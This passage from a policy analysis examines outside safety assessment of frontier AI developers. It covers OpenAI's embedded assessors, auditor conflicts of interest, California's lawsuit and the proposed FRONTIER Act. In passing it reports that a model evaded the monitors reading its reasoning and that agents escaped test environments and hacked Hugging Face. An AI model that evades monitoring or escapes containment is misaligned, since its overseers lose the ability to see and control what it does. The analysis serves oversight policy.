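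| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough that Apollo could find it false. Checking the fourth is especially useful because OpenAI has admitted that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors that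 read its reasoning.

METR can set its own priorities within the one training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have agreed only in principle to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's first visit lasts six weeks. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also learn how test results affect decisions to release models. None of the current assignments covers the decision about a model's safety level, and the return visit would bring an assessor closer to it. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

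OpenAI's critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

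OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also has legitimate secrets to protect. A full record of internal messages would contain a lot of commercial information, which AI companies worry assessors could carry to rivals. Restricting conversations is harder to justify, because an employee who thinks the company has hidden a problem is unlikely to raise it if the company must be told about the meeting first. Inspectors of select agent laboratories routinely interview staff.

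Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are better than those for the summer pilot. In the pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the new terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

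Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article's description of the November agreements is largely fair, but an assessor with limited access can still find serious faults, as METR and Redwood did in the summer.

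### Who pays the assessors

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its assessors' work. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so a severe report could damage a product that Accenture helps to promote. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

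METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it took none from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. This makes METR less likely to need a developer's money, but it still needs developers' cooperation. It has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, because it has access to their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power.

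Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but he thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Finding faults for OpenAI's researchers to fix is useful, but it gives the public little basis for judging whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

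SB 813 allows approved auditors to charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided that no payment depends on the result. An auditor may still worry that an unfavourable report will lose it the next contract. Suppose a developer pays an auditor a fixed fee of $2 million a year, and an unfavourable report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. The report then costs the auditor an expected $800,000 in fees the following year.

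Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, makes the same point to CNBC, asking whether an auditor would lose business after a critical report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, also worries that assessors without government oversight will "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. SB 813 does require the agency to have a procedure for removing an auditor whose conflicts of interest impair its independence. But someone would first have to notice that an audit was lenient, and the law does not provide for anyone to repeat an audit.

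### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

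OpenAI disputed this account and said that it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Both explanations could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy by giving an assessor information that the assessor needs. Without seeing the messages and the policy, the public cannot tell whether the employees shared something they should have kept secret or OpenAI punished ordinary cooperation.

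Whoever is right, the dispute may make other staff less willing to talk to assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account is not a survey of the staff, but even people who accept OpenAI's explanation now have a reason to say as little as possible to an assessor until they know exactly what the policy allows.

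SB 53 prohibits AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with the relevant authority inside the company. The list does not include outside assessors such as METR, so an employee who reports only to an assessor can't be sure of protection under SB 53, though older California whistleblower rules still apply. The legislature could extend the list to the verification organizations that California will approve under SB 813.

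### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its four assessors. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

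The case rests on two older areas of law: California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI's safety practices. When the company reorganized in October 2025, he negotiated concessions that he said would ensure it prioritized safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

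According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to the complaint as reported in *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, from the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If so, the Attorney General learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. His office, unlike any voluntary assessor, can issue subpoenas, and it had served one on OpenAI in the autumn. Even so, the office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

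SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. A developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can also count if it undermines the developer's controls, materially increases catastrophic risk, and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident might not meet either definition.

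Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would together owe $400,000. The court might count many more violations, for example by treating every misleading statement as a separate one. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

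OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack, and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. The problem is not unique to OpenAI, since agents also escaped the limits of tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the suit concerns whether OpenAI took adequate precautions and described them honestly, which does not depend on whether other developers had similar failures.

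No court had ruled on either claim by 17 November. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter later that week. If the case goes to trial, the court could decide whether OpenAI's testing was unsafe and whether its public statements were misleading without considering whether a model was at the right safety level.

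## What an outside body would need to assign AI safety levels

No American authority is responsible for assigning safety levels to AI models. A body that did this could take at least three forms. Under agency review, a government agency would assign every level. Under licensed verification, government-licensed private organizations would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Under shared classification, adapted from NIH's draft biology policy, developers would classify familiar models, and an agency would decide novel cases and any request to weaken safeguards.

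Members of Congress have introduced bills similar to the first two. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create licensed verification for the largest developers. The American AI Security Act, from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release, which is close to agency review.

### Legal authority

NIH has power over universities because it funds their research. AI companies do not depend on research grants, so the government would need another source of power over them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. But a developer could avoid the audit by turning down the contract.

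President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 does not grant the power either. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. A federal body with binding powers would probably need an act of Congress.

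Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and referrals to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Trahan outlined major revisions on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November. The bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before it ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so a successor bill may be stricter.

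The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has three tiers. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
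| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an outsider each year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The verifier would judge whether a whole framework is strict enough, which no current American check does. But its first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law, or later if licensing was slow. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have to report at least every six months.

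States might have to stop enforcing their own laws long before then. The bill would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targets. The bar has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan's revisions would let stricter state laws stand. That would remove most of this problem.

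### Common definitions

A body that assigned levels would need a single scale for all companies, because Microsoft and OpenAI would currently assign different levels to the same biological ability. The FRONTIER Act does not create such a scale. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include requirements for thresholds, but each developer would still describe the thresholds it used.

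The verifier would instead ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how large and how likely each is. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $200 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so on a simple reading the risk would be acceptable. Biosafety levels are not set by weighing benefits against risk in this way, so a laboratory with a promising vaccine project still needs BSL-4 for a BSL-4 agent.

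Each applicant for a licence would also propose its own tests and measures. Fathom (2026), which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing organizations will keep improving their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law.

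Tests can become outdated within months, but the harm that a threshold describes changes much more slowly. An agency could define the harm and a fixed baseline, such as what a team could do with the AI of 2023, and let assessors update the tests. Without a shared definition and baseline, two verifiers could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

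### When the review happens

Gottheimer's bill would require review before a model's first release and before the release of a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take 30 more. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about eleven weeks, so a full 60-day review would take up most of the time between such releases unless it overlapped with the company's own testing.

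A review before release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and at least one of the models behind them was unreleased. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. It would apparently not have applied to the attack that prompted it.

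The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wants to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The Act's weakness is that the verifier reports on a fixed schedule, so a developer that released a model every eleven weeks could release two between reports. The verifier would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer held, but the developer would not have to delay a release until it arrived.

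Requiring approval before training would avoid both problems, but the decision would rest on a forecast. Having developers notify the agency before a large training run would be more practical, and would let the agency reserve assessors for the model months in advance.

### Access and secrecy

An assessor needs the version of the model without safeguards, the company's records and the freedom to talk to its staff. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers timely access to unredacted materials, systems and personnel. A developer could impose security rules only if they were "narrowly tailored", and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its work. The bill does not specify who would pay for the computing power for tests. Apollo Research has weaker terms at OpenAI, which must approve in advance the employees Apollo may speak to.

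Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that grade audits rather than models, so a developer could rate a model Critical based on a very shallow audit.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Frontier AI generally, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and assess risk across the company | The leading developers, in the near term |
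| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Pilot projects; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Pilot projects, after AAL-3; not yet feasible |

Even an AAL-2 audit could miss a determined fraud like the one at the breast implant maker PIP. An outside body would therefore need both good auditors and penalties for lying. The FRONTIER Act would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation in its response to an assessment.

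AI companies object that deep access puts their secrets at risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry criticism of the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and that an AI could summarize information too sensitive to share directly. The AI summaries are less reassuring, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack caught several errors in an AI's analysis of the transcripts.

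Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a redacted version of each assessment within 30 days, and the government's copy would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they considered excessive. Journalists and independent researchers could not request a review, though some of them would be well placed to notice what was missing.

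### Expertise

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He told CBS News that he wants the government to test new models and say "'This is OK' or 'Make these changes'" (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*). Clearances are an advantage when a test involves classified knowledge of weapons. But the NSA specializes in communications and computer security and would probably need help with biology. The reviews that MeriTalk describes cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not models that resist human control.

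The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. It would also require a verifier to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, although many of the best candidates for the job will have worked there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. A long period would better protect against divided loyalties, but it would also keep scarce experts out of jobs where they are needed.

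Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. This gives them useful experience, but some of these organizations could gain business from mandatory audits.

### Funding and independence

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own verifiers. For the yearly compliance check, the bill forbids the developer and verifier to have a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the result. For the more important question of whether safeguards are adequate, it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department.

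The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but the threat is weak if failures are rarely discovered. For example, a lenient verifier with a 2% chance each year of a visible failure among its clients would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one.

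Repeat assessments could reveal a verifier's leniency sooner. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, a power that California's SB 813 does not provide. If the department had a different verifier repeat one assessment in five, a verifier that wrote two reports a year would have one repeated about every two and a half years.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers to do their work well. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because few small organizations could insure themselves against a billion-dollar claim. But the protection makes the licensing authority's own checks more important.

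A common pool would deal with the conflict more directly. Developers would pay fees to the agency, and the agency would choose and pay the assessor. An assessor could criticize a developer without losing a client, as long as the agency ignored past findings when it assigned work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such alternatives. The FRONTIER Act already includes fees for large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

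Taxpayers could pay instead, but this would make inspection vulnerable to disputes in Congress. The 43-day federal government shutdown in 2025 delayed reports on select agent laboratories. Fees would be more dependable if the agency could keep and spend them during a shutdown.

Somebody also has to oversee the assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The June draft gave the licensing job to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The change has an advantage, because the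 center tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and might hesitate to upset them. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would therefore be less protected from political pressure than a separate board.

### Deadlines and appeals

A deadline matters mainly because of what happens when the agency misses it. Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer could then release the model. This prevents endless delay, but an agency with too few staff would approve models by default without examining them. NIH's draft policy instead sets no deadline and makes laboratories wait for a decision on a new agent.

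A better rule would let the developer release the model after the deadline if it used the safeguards for the next level up. Delays at the agency would then neither block a release nor let the developer avoid strong safeguards. A model already at the highest level would still have to wait.

Developers need a way to challenge an agency's mistakes. If the Secretary of Commerce restricted a model under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and justify the order with adequate evidence. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. The developer could challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, but it would stay in force unless the court ruled otherwise.

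The bill gives no comparable right to people who think a level is too low. If only developers can appeal, they will challenge decisions that are too strict, and lenient ones will stand. Congress could let a state attorney general or a government testing institute request a second assessment, but it would have to limit such requests, since a company might lobby for one to delay a competitor.

### Power to restrict a model

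The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary strong emergency powers. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part, and the order would also cover modified versions and later models trained substantially on the original model's outputs. A violation could cost $10 million a day, about 4.5% of what Anthropic earned per day at its October run rate. A wilful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison, which would probably concern executives more.

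These powers require an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. If it found inadequate safeguards but no imminent risk, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on that response.

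The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it does not directly require the developer to make the corrections. Without such rules, a developer could apparently leave a known weakness in place as long as it replied truthfully and on time. A select agent laboratory, by contrast, must normally correct violations within 30 days.

Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revisions would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This is probably the most important change she has outlined, because most safety problems are easiest to fix while they are still too small to justify an emergency order.

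### Comparing the three designs

| | Agency review | Licensed verification | Shared classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders decide | The level of every model | Whether a developer's framework and safeguards are adequate | The level of novel models, and any weakening of safeguards |
| When | Before release | At least every six months | Before a novel model is released or safeguards are weakened |
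| Who chooses the assessor | The government | The developer, from a licensed list | The government |
| Main weakness | Delays if the agency lacks staff | Developers can favour lenient verifiers | Someone has to decide what counts as novel |

Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a stricter version of agency review than Gottheimer's. The government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Developers would also need a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Isolated facilities would help keep agents from escaping during tests, but only if the government built them better than OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute built theirs.

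Licensed verification has a different advantage, because a verifier examines the whole company. It could discover that supposedly isolated agents shared a software store, but an agency that received only a finished model could not. The two designs could be combined, with verifiers checking a company's practices and an agency assigning the safety levels.

Under shared classification, the agency would concentrate on the hardest cases. OpenAI would have had to submit Astra to the agency when OpenAI first suspected that Astra had Critical abilities, and Anthropic would have needed the agency's approval to rewrite its CB-2 threshold if the new wording could lead to weaker safeguards. The agency would publish its decisions so other developers could follow them in similar cases.

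A developer could avoid review by calling a new model familiar, so the definition of novelty would have to use facts that the agency could check. For example, a model could count as novel if it scored well above every model reviewed before it on a common set of tests, or if its developer could not rule out that it had reached a new threshold. Weak testing could still miss a novel ability, so the agency would also need to run its own tests on a sample of the models classed as familiar.

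### How many assessors would it take?

The number of assessors needed is the number of cases a year, times the assessor-weeks each case takes, divided by the weeks one assessor can work in a year. The figures below are assumptions chosen to fit the few available examples.

METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks. If each released a model every three months, roughly OpenAI's recent pace, the agency would face 48 models a year. Suppose each model needed four people for four weeks in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and automated AI research. Four weeks is 20 business days, which is often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Each model would then take 48 assessor-weeks. An assessor might have 40 weeks a year for this work after leave and training.

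The estimate for licensed verification assumes that five companies qualify as very large and that each six-monthly report takes as much work as Apollo's present assignment at OpenAI, about 104 assessor-weeks (six people for four months). The estimate for shared classification assumes that the agency reviews twelve novel models, checks four familiar ones, and handles twelve requests to weaken safeguards at 12 assessor-weeks each.

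| Design | Cases a year | Assessor-weeks | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency review | 48 models | 2,304 | 58 |
| Licensed verification | 10 reports | 1,040 | 26 |
| Shared classification | 16 models and 12 requests | 912 | 23 |

Licensed verification appears to need fewer assessors here mainly because it covers fewer companies. If all twelve companies needed a verifier, it would take about 62 assessors, slightly more than agency review. The estimates leave out managers, lawyers and the officials who would license verifiers.

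Recruiting enough assessors would be harder than paying them. Agency review would need nearly ten times as many people as Apollo has assigned to OpenAI, and the agency would have to compete with the developers to hire them. If each assessor cost $500,000 a year, staff would cost $29 million a year, which Anthropic took in about every three hours at its October run rate.

The agency would also have busy periods that average figures don't show. With 48 four-week reviews a year, about 3.7 models would be under review at any time. If release dates were independent, five or more would be under review about 31% of the time, but 58 people can form only four full teams of twelve. The queues would be worse in practice because companies often release models soon after their rivals do. Shared classification would reduce the queue if the agency could borrow specialists in busy months.

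### Delay, capture and the position of large companies

Delay can harm people as well as companies. A hospital waiting for a model that finds software flaws remains exposed to attackers. An agency could reduce this harm by working alongside the developer's testers and letting trusted defenders use the model during the review. But if a model is dangerous enough to need review, some delay is necessary to assess it before criminals have it.

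An agency may also come to share the views of the industry it regulates, because its staff talk to the companies every day and may hope to work for them. Giving the decision to an outside agency therefore does not guarantee independence, as GAO found when it examined the select agent programme. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on how independent the verifiers are. Publishing decisions and repeating assessments would help more, because outsiders could see whether the agency treated similar models alike. An agency that shared the industry's views might still be better than self-classification, because it would not own shares in the developer.

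Small companies might fear that compliance costs would entrench the large ones, which do have influence over the rules. Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and that federal legislation modelled on them would meet less industry resistance. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It may do so because it wants better oversight, because it can bear the cost more easily than its rivals, or both.

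The bill's size tiers address much of this objection. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". A start-up would need a licensed verifier only once it had both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

But the tiers depend on money, and a developer can build a dangerous model without earning revenue. A well-funded laboratory that spent $20 billion and gave its models away could stay below the revenue limit and avoid a verifier. The Commerce Department could raise the limits but not lower them, so it could not respond if cheaper training let small companies build equally dangerous models. Congress could fix this by also requiring outside review for any developer whose model reached a common ability threshold. The agency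 could charge small developers less, as long as the review was just as thorough.
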